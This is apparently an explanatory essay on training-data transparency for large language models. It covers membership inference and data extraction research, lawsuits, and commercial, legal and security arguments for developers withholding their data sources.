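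*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluates five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. The models were trained on the Pile, so the researchers knew which texts the training data contained. In most settings, the tests did barely better than chance. One likely reason is that a large model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so a single page has little effect on the model. Another is that a page outside the training data often shares long passages with pages inside it.

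Some earlier tests had looked much more successful because of how researchers chose their examples. If the texts from the training data were written before a certain date and the others after it, a test could separate them by detecting newer names and events. Given two articles from the same week, only one of them in the training data, such a test would fail to tell which one it was.

Membership tests, which check whether a model was trained on a given text, work better when they combine evidence from many documents. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) looks for small differences between how a model handles a collection of texts by the same owner and how it handles similar texts that the developer cannot have used, such as unpublished drafts. A newspaper might have enough unpublished texts for this comparison, but someone who wrote a single article would not. Many membership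 tests also need the probabilities that a model gives to each token, which commercial developers often withhold.

Extracting memorised text from a model gives firmer evidence of what it was trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages that it seemed to have memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data, including some that contained people's names and contact details. If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, that passage is almost certainly in its training data. But a model memorises only a small part of its training data, so failing to extract a passage does little to show that it was absent.

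Lawsuits can uncover more, because a court can order a developer to hand over its records. The public learned about Anthropic's pirated books this way. But a lawsuit is expensive and can take years, and the court may keep much of the evidence confidential.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their data private. The choice and filtering of text strongly affect a model's quality, as the DCLM competition showed, so a full description would help competitors. xAI's claim about trade secrets rests on this argument, which applies much better to filters and mixing proportions than to the names of sources. If a competitor learned that a company had crawled a certain newspaper, it would still not know how the company had processed the articles or how often it had repeated them. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argued that trade secrets should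 not be "a blanket justification" for withholding information in which the public has a legitimate interest.

Licences can also limit disclosure, since a supplier may forbid a developer to publish details of their agreement. Droste and colleagues report aggregate figures for commercially licensed text and its exact share of the training data. Readers then know how much the model relied on such text, even if they can't inspect it.

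Disclosure also brings legal risk. Meta named Books3 as a source for Llama 1, and authors who sued the company in 2023 used that statement in their complaint. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits encourage developers to reveal less. Withholding information is reasonable for a company, but legal risk is a poor argument against a legal duty to disclose, because one purpose of the EU summary is to help people enforce their rights. If developers could withhold information because it might support a claim, the summary would fail when copyright holders need it most.

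Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) suggested that developers who had not yet published EU training-data summaries were stalling, and that reusing a corpus across models gave them another reason to wait. A summary for a new model could reveal the training data of an older one, whose summary is not legally due until August 2027.

The security argument for withholding sources is that attackers could use a list of them to plant harmful text or images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that someone could have bought enough expired domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. That attack relied on a public list of the exact addresses people would later download the images from. A list of websites from a completed crawl would not let anyone change the text already collected, but it could help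 an attacker target the developer's next crawl. The risk is therefore a better reason to withhold exact addresses and crawling schedules than the names of large websites.

Developers can publish far more and still build a capable model, as fully open models show. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit, released OLMo 3 with its training data and code. In tests by Droste and colleagues, Soofi S, built by a publicly funded consortium, scored higher than OLMo 3 in both English and German. It also scored about as well as open models with 14 to 27 billion parameters, several times as many as Soofi S uses for each token. But these two developers have less to lose from helping competitors than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and neither model competes with the strongest commercial ones. IBM is a closer comparison because it sells its models to businesses, and it still scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency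 index.
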